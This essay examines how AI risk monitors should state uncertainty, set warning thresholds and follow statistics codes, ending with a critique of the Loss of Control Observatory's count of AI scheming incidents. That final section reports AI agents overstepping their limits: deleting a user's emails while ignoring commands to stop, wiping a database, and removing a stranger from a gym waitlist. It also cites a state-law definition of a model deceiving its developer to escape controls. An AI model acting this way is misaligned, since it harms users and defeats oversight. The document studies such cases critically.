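Stating uncertainty sometimes reduces trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two trials of a summary of medical evidence. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language version made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway. The drop in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. People can also react in opposite ways, which an average doesn't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

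A monitoring body should give a range instead of vaguely saying that a figure is uncertain. It should also explain whether the range is wide. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the range made no difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding the word "estimated" did not help, because readers did not take it to mean that the number was uncertain.

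These experiments offer only limited reassurance for AI trend claims. The range van der Bles and colleagues gave for a change in unemployment ran from a fall of 17,000 to a fall of 215,000, so readers knew the direction. A range from −5% to +24% leaves the direction uncertain, which may reduce trust more. The experiments also concerned uncertainty about a number, while the main doubt about AI incident counts is often the quality of the evidence behind them.

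### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, reports these two kinds of doubt separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Its confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

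The IPCC's 2021 report used both scales for tropical cyclones. It said the share of cyclones reaching the strongest categories had likely risen over four decades. It assigned low confidence to any long-term trend in the total number, because ships and coastal stations missed many storms before satellites existed. AI incident databases are similarly incomplete for their early years.

However, readers misjudge the likelihood words. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports on 25 groups of people in 24 countries. People consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

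The confidence scale can also mislead readers, who may take "low confidence in a rise" to mean that a rise is improbable, when it means the evidence is too poor to tell. An AI monitoring body could avoid both problems by writing, for example, "There is about a 70% chance that frauds per use rose, but this estimate could change a lot because our only measure of use is a count of accounts."

### The case for warning early

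Researchers who honestly report a 70% chance that AI risk is rising still have to decide whether to publish that estimate now or wait for better evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts prepares for governments, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

People who favour early warnings point out that harm continues while statisticians wait. Suppose an AI system causes 20 serious harms a month, the number doubles every six months, and a monitoring body needs a year to be sure of the rise. By the end of that year, the rate is 80 harms a month and about 520 people have been harmed, compared with 240 if the rate had stayed level. If an earlier warning would have led to effective safeguards, many of those people were harmed because the body waited to be sure.

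Waiting may also never produce proof. If AI raised the rate of successful attacks on a power grid from one every 50 years to one every ten, the next decade would probably contain one attack or none. No statistical test could establish a trend from a single attack, and by the time there had been several, a warning would be of little use.

Other fields issue warnings based on limited evidence. US officials suspended the rotavirus vaccine in 1999 after only fifteen reports. As Hurricane Harvey began to flood Texas in 2017, the National Weather Service announced that "all impacts are unknown & beyond anything experienced", a message that Manski praises for its openness. Officials don't necessarily lose trust by acting cautiously. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites a Canadian study in which people read about a disputed risk from a microbe in tap water. They trusted the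 government slightly more when it described a potential risk and recommended precautions.

### The case for waiting

The opposing argument is that many alarms based on weak evidence are false. Suppose an organization monitors 100 indicators, five of which are truly rising. A sensitive test that catches 80% of real rises and gives a false alarm on 20% of the other indicators will produce four true alarms and 19 false ones. A stricter test that catches half of the real rises, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will produce two or three true alarms and about one false one. The sensitive test finds one or two more real rises, but officials must investigate 23 alarms, and most of the public warnings would be wrong.

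False alarms can also lead to deaths. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond an army base, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. False alarms may also make later warnings less effective. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false warnings. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a false alarm before the first had little effect on who evacuated for the second.

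Nobody has comparable evidence for AI warnings. They may be closer to tornado warnings in that people will hear many of them and can rarely check whether each was right. The evidence on trust above doesn't help here, because it measured people's reactions to a single number reported honestly. A body that repeatedly warns of rises that never happened could damage trust much more.

### Setting the threshold

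Both arguments are about costs, and a simple rule combines them. Let p be the probability that the rise is real. Acting when there is no rise costs C_false, and failing to act when there is one costs C_miss, each compared with the right decision. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

**p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)**

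C_miss should include only harm that the action would have prevented, less what the action would have cost. If a warning would prevent a tenth of the harm, the other nine tenths don't count as a cost of staying silent. The threshold therefore differs between responses to the same hazard, as these invented costs show:

| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for its data | £0.1 million | £1.9 million | 5% |
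| Warn the public | £1 million | £3 million | 25% |
| Suspend the product | £12 million | £8 million | 60% |

At a probability of 40%, the body should ask for data and warn the public, but leave the product on sale. People who demand proof may be right about withdrawing the product, and those who demand action may be right about requesting data and issuing a warning.

Statistical significance alone can't determine p. Suppose experts thought a rise was 20% likely before seeing the data, and the test catches 60% of real rises with a 5% false-alarm rate. A significant result raises the probability to 75% (0.12 ÷ 0.16). A nonsignificant result lowers it only to about 10%, which is still high enough to justify asking the developer for data. An official who treats "not significant" as "no rise" wouldn't ask, and would miss one real rise for every ten or eleven nonsignificant results.

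Much of the dispute is about how much a false alarm reduces future trust. If a false warning means that fewer people heed the next real one, and that loss is valued at £2 million, C_false for a public warning rises to £3 million and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. For a catastrophe with a C_miss of £300 million, the threshold would still be only 1%. But a body that regularly warned at a probability just above 1% would be wrong almost every time, and C_false would probably grow until the threshold rose above that probability. For very severe, improbable harms, it makes more sense to start with cheap responses that don't draw on public attention, such as asking for data or preparing emergency plans.

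Statisticians can estimate p, but they have no special authority to decide how bad a death or a product ban is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, addresses a similar problem with the word "safe", which implies an acceptable level of certainty. Once that level has been defined, scientists can call something safe without qualification. Officials could similarly decide how probable a rise must be before a monitoring body may call it established.

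### Graded claims

A body need not choose between silence and a full trend claim. It could use grades such as these:

| Claim | Probability of a real rise | Least evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 20–65% | One source, or an unregistered finding |
| Probable rise | 66–94% | A registered indicator that rises in most of the listed analyses |
| Established rise | 95% or more | A rise in every listed analysis and in a second source with different reporting |

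Each grade needs to state the smallest rise it counts. If the body gives the eight fraud analyses equal weight and has no prior view, the probability that frauds per use rose at all is about 73%, which would be graded a "probable rise". The probability that they rose by 10% or more is only about 45%, which would be graded a "signal". Without a stated minimum, a body could raise the grade of almost any claim by counting smaller rises.

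The experiments on wording suggest that the grade should always appear with its number. "Signal: a 45% chance that frauds per use rose by at least a tenth" is clearer than "there are signs of a possible rise", and probably reduces trust less. A signal should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months later, when the body must upgrade it, renew it with new evidence or withdraw it. Otherwise old signals accumulate, and someone can later quote only those that came true.

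Withdrawing a signal may do little damage if the body that issued it stated its doubts at the start. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, trust held up better if the authority had stated its uncertainty. The participants were a convenience sample. They also saw only one reversal, so the result is weak evidence about trust after repeated reversals.

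A reporting body can test its grades over time. If it issues 20 claims of a probable rise, between about 13 and 19 should hold up once late reports and better data arrive. If only eight do, its staff are overconfident and should require more evidence before calling a rise probable.

### Expert panels and the lesson of 2009

Abraham and colleagues propose a different kind of grade. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, published in April 2026, they argue that no formula can read risk from incident counts, and that a panel of experts should declare which of six phases each type of harm is in:

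1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate stays high, and safeguards have made little difference.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work, though some risk remains.

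The panel would combine incident data and statistical models with its knowledge of how people use the technology. Each phase comes with suggested responses, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits. Officials would get a usable judgement without waiting for an exact rate, and experts can notice changes that the models can't include, such as a company leaving the market.

The conference abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* states that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports only one reading of the self-driving incidents and no panel of outside experts. That reading picks out three events: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. The official collision record used for comparison begins in 2019,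 so it can't confirm the first. The two Cruise events fall six months and two months after change-points that an algorithm found in that record. The algorithm also found three change-points that match none of the events. The reading was not a blind test, because Abraham and colleagues already had the collision record, though they chose not to use companies' safety reports.

The reading's answer also came largely from its assumption that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents reflect changes in miles driven. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. It doesn't test the main question of whether experts can tell when risk has changed.

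The phases are also too imprecise for two panels to apply them consistently. Under the paper's scoring rules, a month with low risk and a rising trend qualifies as both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". Deepfakes since March 2022 are "endemic mitigated" under the rules but "endemic unmitigated" in the main text, because no intervention had been shown to work. For self-driving cars, a small change in one threshold moves 26 months, a fifth of the series, between these same two labels. The latest label for self-driving cars was "rapid expansion", based on February 2025 alone, although the paper's forecast was a return to "endemic mitigated" the next month.

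A better test would give several independent panels the same incident data, with company names and the official record hidden. Each member would write down a probability for every phase before any discussion. Researchers could then measure how often the panels agreed and whether they matched the official record more closely than a simple rule did.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has already tried phases on a large scale. In June 2009 it declared phase 6, the highest, for a new H1N1 influenza. Its phases measured how far a virus had spread between countries, not how ill it made people, so the declaration was correct by its own definition even though the WHO judged the pandemic's severity to be moderate. But many people took the top phase to mean the greatest danger, and some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared it. When most cases proved mild and countries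 had vaccine to spare, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some alleged that drug companies had influenced it.

An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for having no consistent measure of severity and for keeping its advisory committee's members secret during the pandemic. It also called for simpler phases. In 2013 the WHO reduced the six phases to four and told countries to base their responses on their own risk assessments. Even the idea that the pandemic had been mild was based on incomplete counts. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that 150,000 to 575,000 people had died in the first year.

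The AI phases share some of the features that caused trouble. The "rapid expansion" phase could describe a wave of trivial chatbot errors or a wave of suicides, yet it has the same responses attached in both cases. A panel should publish a separate severity rating, name its members and their interests when it makes a declaration, and leave the response to officials.

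## Rules for publishing, revising and staying independent

Readers will discount a warning about AI risk if they suspect somebody timed it to suit a minister. Statistics offices guard against this with written rules about when a figure comes out, who sees it first and what happens if it is wrong. In Britain, the third edition of the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) sets out these rules. They bind the producers of official statistics, which government bodies produce under a code of practice.

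### What the British code requires

Producers must publish a release calendar covering the next 12 months and, where possible, give the exact date and time four weeks ahead. Releases normally appear at 9.30am on a weekday. To move a date, staff need the agreement of their organisation's Chief Statistician, the official accountable for statistical decisions, and must promptly announce the change and the reason. If a minister had a bad figure delayed until after an election, the public could therefore see that it was late.

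Only people who produce or check the figures, or who need them for operational reasons, may see them before release, and the producer keeps a list of their names. Separate legislation lets ministers and some officials see the final version early, usually up to 24 hours before publication. The ONS ended this privilege for its own figures in 2017. One risk is that someone with early access will hint at the figures. In the United States on 1 June 2018, President Trump, who already knew that month's jobs figures, tweeted about an hour before their release that he was looking forward to them. Traders took this as a hint of good news, and the dollar rose.

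The release itself must contain no ministerial statements. A minister can still comment on the figures elsewhere, with a link to the source.

Producers must give notice before they change a method and explain how much the change matters. Where possible, they must also publish a consistent back series (earlier figures recalculated by the new method). The OECD's relabelling of its older incidents would produce such a series.

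A revision is a published change to a figure already released. Producers must publish revisions and corrections of errors as soon as possible and clearly explain their nature and scale. Suppose a database reported 200 incidents for 2027 and now holds 230. Late reports added 22, a new search of old newspapers added 12, and editors deleted 4 duplicates. If the notice gave only the new total, readers would not know that 12 of the added incidents came from editors searching harder.

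Producers must also explain how uncertainty affects the use of a figure and, where possible, estimate the error. The words "where possible" weaken several of these rules, because a reluctant producer could leave out the error estimate and the back series and still claim to comply. Readers of a trend claim often need those two things most.

### Labels and the regulator's powers

The Office for Statistics Regulation is independent of ministers and separate from the ONS, according to its page *What we do*. It assesses official statistics against the code and decides which gain or lose accreditation. Police-recorded crime statistics lost theirs in 2014. If the regulator thinks a department's unaccredited figures need an assessment, the minister must state publicly whether and when the department will agree to one. The regulator cannot fine anyone or block a release, so it relies mostly on public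 embarrassment to enforce the code.

Producers can temporarily label a new series "official statistics in development" while they test it with users, but they must already be confident that the figures inform understanding. The regulator's *Official Statistics Policy* also excludes research published mainly to illustrate a method.

The third edition added standards for the public use of statistics, data and wider analysis, which includes research and modelling. According to the regulator's summary of changes, the standards apply to ministers, special advisers and press officers as well as analysts. Public bodies should publish a figure before they use it in a speech or press release, or at the same time, avoid cherry-picking or undue certainty, and follow their analysts' advice. In its guidance, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) suggests that staff consider whether to correct a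 likely misreading in advance, or "pre-bunk" it.

Compliance may take time. Ed Humpherson, the head of the statistics regulator, reports in Civil Service World's *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms* that few of the government press releases the regulator reviewed gave the source of their numbers.

Organisations outside official statistics, such as a think tank or a crowd-sourced incident database, can join a voluntary scheme by committing to the code's principles. The regulator lists them on a public register and encourages them to publish a statement of how they comply. Membership shows only that an organisation has made this commitment, because it does not involve the assessment that accredited statistics must pass.

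### Whether the code binds the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* defines official statistics to include "statistics produced by a government department". Read literally, this definition covers the success rates and doubling times that the Institute produces. The regulator's policy also cites a UN handbook under which a statistics producer's figures count as official unless the producer states otherwise.

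In practice, the government seems to treat the Institute's work as research. The press release for its trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, does not mention official statistics, although producers must state that status in any official release. The most reasonable conclusion is that the reports are not currently official statistics, though the law would allow the department to make them so. That leaves the Institute with the lighter set of rules:

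| Rule | Applies to the Institute's reports now? |
|---|---|
| 12-month release calendar | No |
| Limits on early access | No |
| Notice of method changes, with a back series where possible | No |
| Error estimates where possible | No |
| Figures published no later than officials use them | Yes |
| Figures published separately from ministerial statements | Yes |
| No cherry-picking or undue certainty | Yes |

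The press release gives good context by explaining that the results come from controlled tests and are not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". It also quotes the AI minister, which is probably acceptable because the report is a separate document.

Its figures look more certain than they are. Like the report's executive summary, it gives the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks without calling it an upper bound. It also describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules. That number comes from one comparison between model generations, and readers could easily mistake it for a general rate of progress. The government promises that the report will appear regularly but gives no date for the next one.

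The department could apply the full code without setting up anything new. It already has a Chief Statistician and, since May 2026, updated policies on releases and revisions. It also produces the Cyber Security Breaches Survey with the Home Office, and the Office for Statistics Regulation has reviewed that survey against the code. The Institute's research could qualify as official statistics, because the Government Statistical Service's *Labelling official statistics* lists research among the possible sources.

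The Institute would lose some control. *Understanding the difference between Official Statistics and published Management Information*, also from the regulator, explains that a Chief Statistician takes independent decisions on official statistics with the minister's authority. A Chief Statistician who knows little about testing AI models could then overrule experts. But the Chief Statistician would mainly decide ordinary statistical questions, such as whether a doubling time needs an interval.

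### Other codes, and a dismissal in Washington

International rules cover similar ground but differ in how far they protect the statistician:

| | Release dates | Separation from politics | Removing the chief statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | 12-month calendar | No ministerial statements in the release | No rule |
| UN Fundamental Principles | No specific rule | Impartiality and equal access | No rule |
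| European Statistics Code of Practice | Announced in advance | Releases kept apart from policy statements | Only on legal grounds that do not compromise independence |
| US statistical policy directives | Published schedule | Policy-neutral releases; other officials must wait before commenting | No rule |

The UN's ten principles, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, also entitle statistical agencies to comment publicly when others misuse their figures. The White House budget office, which answers to the president, issues and interprets the American directives. The directives are written for statistical agencies, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, is not officially recognised as one.

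The American rules faced a hard test on 1 August 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. The June figure fell from 147,000 to 14,000. Hours later President Trump ordered the dismissal of the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The revisions were unusually large, but the Bureau routinely recalculates its figures when employers return questionnaires late, much as an incident database adds late reports. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

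The directives did not prevent it. The commissioner has a four-year term, but the law allows the president to end it early without giving a reason.

The rules on publishing held up better. On 5 September the Bureau released its next report on schedule under an acting commissioner, and revised its June figure again, this time to a loss of 13,000 jobs. Its methods and its record of past revisions were already public, so outsiders could judge the accusation. But even when reports come out on schedule, a dismissal could frighten staff out of making a revision, and outsiders would have no way to detect that.

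Stronger wording might help, but it would not guarantee independence. The European code gives the heads of statistics offices sole responsibility for the content and timing of releases. In 2017, a Greek court nevertheless convicted Andreas Georgiou, the former head of the national statistics office, for sending deficit figures to the EU without his board's approval.

An AI monitoring body will eventually have to publish an awkward revision too. It can prepare by printing the usual size of its revisions beside every first figure, so that readers are less likely to take a large correction as an admission of fault. It also needs a law that limits the grounds for removing its head, because its own code of practice cannot bind the minister who appointed them.

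### How a blog post became a study

Figures can also go wrong without political pressure. The AI Incident Database's claim that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model" was a heading in Atherton's regular roundup of 2 February 2026. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* traces the Guardian headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds" to that claim.

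The post supported the word "industrial", since it described deepfakes as the front end of "an industrial fraud stack", but it did not support the word "study". Atherton had listed the 108 incidents that editors added in three months and described the patterns among them. The post did not compare them with an earlier period or estimate how common such fraud was.

The list also covered much more than fraud. Judging by the titles, about 27 of the 108 entries describe scams that used deepfakes or cloned voices. The database dates only 16 of those to the three months in question, and two go back to 2023. Other entries include a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell and a self-driving car that ran over a cat.

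Within a week, trade publications had turned a description of recurring cases into a finding that fraud was increasing. On the day of the Guardian story, Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, described the 108 incidents of all kinds as "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" and called investment scams the fastest-growing use of deepfakes. Three days later, TechCentral.ie (2026) put the increase in its headline, *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study*.

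The post gave good evidence that the same kind of deepfake scam had appeared in many countries, from Thailand to Guernsey. Deepfake fraud may well have been increasing, but the post could not show that. There was also no study behind the post, so a minister who cited one could not have produced it if asked.

The British code requires producers to point out likely misinterpretations, monitor how others use their statistics, and challenge notable misuse. The AI Incident Database is private and has no such obligations. A warning directly under the heading could have read: "About one in four of this quarter's new entries involve deepfake fraud. Because this is a list of cases rather than a study, it cannot show whether such fraud is rising." A reporter in a hurry might have ignored the warning, but a sub-editor could have checked the headline against it.

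### State summaries of AI incidents

Laws in California, New York and Illinois will soon produce new public statistics. They require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, which must then publish an anonymised summary each year or send one to lawmakers.

| | Law takes effect | Developer's deadline | First summary due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | 1 January 2027 |
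| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | 1 January 2029 |

Only California's summary is due in 2027. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, confirms the date. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, gives New York's later date, as does IRMI's commentary on the act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates.

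The first summaries may contain very few incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four kinds of event:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
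- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. Most deepfake fraud would not qualify, however many victims it had. A summary with no incidents would show only that nobody had reported an event of these rare kinds, and would not be evidence that AI was safe.

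Later summaries will be hard to compare with earlier ones because the California statute, as published on CounselStack, requires the office to cover incidents it has *reviewed* since the last report, not those that occurred since then. Suppose 10 qualifying incidents happen every year. If a new office reviews 4 in its first year and 16 in its second, including the 6 left over, the published number quadruples even though incidents are no more frequent.

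Coverage can also change without any change in the law. The duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass that fixed threshold, and the number of reports will rise even if each company is as safe as before. The count can also fall for legal reasons. All three states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, and California allows this even if the federal rule does not require a report to the state. If large developers chose to comply with the federal rule instead, incidents could disappear from California's figures.

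Adding the three states' counts together would create another false rise, since one incident may trigger a report in each. Because the summaries are anonymous, duplicates are hard to remove and researchers can't match the summaries to news-based databases. Those databases will probably change too, because official summaries will prompt journalists to look for the cases behind them.

Analysts should treat each law's start date, and any later change in who must report, as a break in the series. The state offices could make this easier by publishing the number of incidents by date of occurrence, the number of developers covered and the size of the backlog. These figures would not identify a company if the offices grouped small numbers together.

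### Whether AI moves too fast for a calendar

People who build or test AI systems may object that rules made for unemployment figures are too slow. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a horizon that was accurate in January would be about a third of the current one by July. An annual report would be out of date for most of the year.

A release calendar fixes publication dates, but these can be monthly rather than yearly, and the code tells producers to publish as soon as their statistics are ready. In 2020 the ONS set up a survey of COVID-19 infections in a few weeks, published its first results on 14 May and then reported weekly, with uncertainty intervals around its estimates. The survey required a lot of money and staff, which an AI monitoring body might not have.

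The code also allows unscheduled releases, which a monitoring body could use in an emergency, but this option is easy to abuse. If a minister can decide when to use it, alarming figures may come out early when the government wants new powers, and late when it wants investment. The Chief Statistician should make the decision, and the body should publish the full figures and the reason for the early release on the same day.

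An emergency route can also lead a body to publish false alarms, because a series checked every month will sometimes jump by chance. Suppose a monthly count averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and staff use the emergency route whenever it exceeds 115. Even if risk never changes, they will use the route at least once in about 56% of years, and the next scheduled figure will usually be lower. An emergency release should therefore report the event or the count without claiming a trend, and give the date when a fuller analysis will follow. The body should also publish how often it uses the emergency route, because using it in most months would defeat the purpose of a release calendar.

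Many emergencies don't require publishing a statistic within hours. The UK Health Security Agency's *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for statistics* describes an operational access policy for decision makers who need the agency's data to protect public health. An AI monitoring body could likewise tell a developer about a dangerous flaw immediately, record who knew, and publish the statistic on the planned date. This works only when a few people can fix the problem. If the public has to act, for example by ignoring a new kind of phone call, an early warning is worth disrupting the planned release.

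### Whether secrecy prevents disclosure

The security objection is stronger, because a detailed test result can help an attacker. If the UK AI Security Institute announced which model gave the best help with recovering a virus, and on which steps, attackers could use the announcement as a guide. Developers also have trade secrets, and the state laws forbid summaries that would compromise them.

Security justifies withholding only some of the details behind a trend claim, however. The Institute could publish an uncertainty interval around its eight-month doubling time, the number of models tested, the date when the tools changed, and a note that some tasks had been replaced, all without revealing a vulnerability. A body that cites security should have to explain why publishing each missing item would be dangerous. California and New York apply a version of this rule to developers' published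 safety documents. Developers must describe and justify any redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

An outsider could then review what the public cannot see. Illinois provides a partial model. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, not whether its incident figures are right.

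When a monitoring body claims a trend, its regulator should choose the reviewer and give them the hidden data. The reviewer would try to reproduce the headline figure, check whether the choice of models or tasks had changed, and recalculate the result without the most influential models or tasks. If the body reported that success rates on dangerous tasks had doubled, the reviewer might publish one paragraph saying that the calculation is correct, but that the rise is 30% without two tasks added last year. This would show readers how much the result depends on those two tasks without revealing them.

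Statistics offices already do something similar for confidential records. The ONS lets accredited researchers analyse them in a secure system, and staff check every result before releasing it. AI test data would need tighter security, and few people have both the clearance and the statistical skill to review it. A reviewer also sees only what the body kept. If staff never recorded the failed runs or the models they dropped, a review that found no problems would offer little assurance, so the body must be required to keep complete records before the review starts.

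## One published claim checked: the Loss of Control Observatory

In late August 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that cases of AI systems escaping their users' control had nearly doubled in a month. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK AI Security Institute. In April the Observatory had claimed a fivefold rise over five months. It has described its method in detail, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning behind both claims.

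### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people share a conversation with an AI system that misbehaved. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. The paper also counts cases of disobedience without concealment, or of concealment alone, and calls all the cases it counts "scheming-related". By August the Observatory was calling them loss-of-control incidents, but the definition given in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) is essentially the same. In one recent case, an AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place.

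Software first collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discards those that are clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the rest, including any text in screenshots, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the post has clear evidence and that a mundane explanation is less plausible, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The last step merges posts about the same event. For 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, the numbers were:

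| Stage | Posts or incidents | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging duplicate reports was essential because 112 of the 895 credible reports concerned a single agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. But some duplicates remained. The paper counts five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although it describes two as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up. The earliest post, from October, seems to describe a database deletion that Fortune had reported in July 2025, so the series evidently dates incidents by the date of the post rather than the event. A few such errors among 698 incidents hardly affect a fivefold rise.

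The scoring threshold matters much more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or higher, so a slightly stricter scoring model could have removed most of the series. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a separate catalogue with a different entry rule, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues selected 52 posts, some showing the behaviours they were looking for and some not. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models scored each one three times. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the highest of the nine, so the team used it for all the posts. As in the MIT pilot, comparing the model with a consensus slightly inflates its agreement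 score. Using one model for the whole period was a good choice because it avoided a series break.

Good agreement on 52 selected posts doesn't show how often the model wrongly flags posts in the real stream, where only about one in 200 scores 5 or more. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of screened reports, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be mistakes. If that error rate were constant, it would make the rise look smaller than it was. It would add about 31 false incidents to the first month's 65 and 53 to the last month's 319, and removing them would turn a fivefold rise into a nearly eightfold one. If the rate instead grew from 0.05% to 0.3%, perhaps because people had begun posting a new kind of screenshot, the true rise would be only about threefold. Experts would have to read thousands of randomly chosen reports to tell which of these happened.

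### The fivefold rise

The first claim compares the first 32 days of the study with the last 32:

| | First month | Last month | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Screened reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |
| Incidents per 10,000 screened reports | 21 | 60 | 2.9 |

Many publishers of incident counts give only a figure like the one in the first row. The Observatory also measured how much people posted about AI misbehaviour, and about AI in general, on the same platform over the same days. Incidents grew much faster than complaints, but they should have grown about as fast if the whole rise had come from more people complaining about AI.

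Chance is not a plausible explanation either. In 1,017 of the 1,024 pairings of a day in the first month with a day in the last, the later day had more incidents (counting a tie as half). The paper's tests treat the days as independent, which they probably aren't, since one alarming post can prompt others for a week. On that assumption, the rise in the daily average is about ten times its standard error. If half of each day's deviation from the average carried over to the next day, the rise would still be about six times its standard error.

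The comparison leaves out the 88 days between the first and last months. Steady growth would have produced about 410 incidents in those days, but the Observatory found 314. Most of the rise therefore came late, and the study ended during a surge. June 2026 had 158 incidents, or 5.3 a day, compared with 2.0 a day in the first month and 10.0 in the last. If the Observatory's method stayed the same, comparing the first month with June would give a 2.6-fold rise instead of a 4.9-fold one.

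An appendix to the paper contains a better analysis, a Poisson regression that uses all 152 days. It estimates that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues added the two measures of posting as controls, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. At the adjusted rate, incidents would rise 2.6-fold over the four months between the midpoints of the two periods. The abstract omits this figure and gives the 4.9-fold rise in incidents and the 1.7-fold rise in posts separately.

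The adjusted estimate is also less certain than it first appears. Its p-value rose from below one in a billion to 0.006 when the team allowed for daily counts that varied 1.8 times as much as a Poisson model assumes. If the growth estimate stayed the same, the new p-value implies a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 5.2 times for the four-month rise. That much extra variation should not have weakened the result so severely. Some statistical software fixes the clustering parameter α at 1 unless the analyst changes it. This default would explain most of the difference and make the interval too wide.

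### What the comparison series miss

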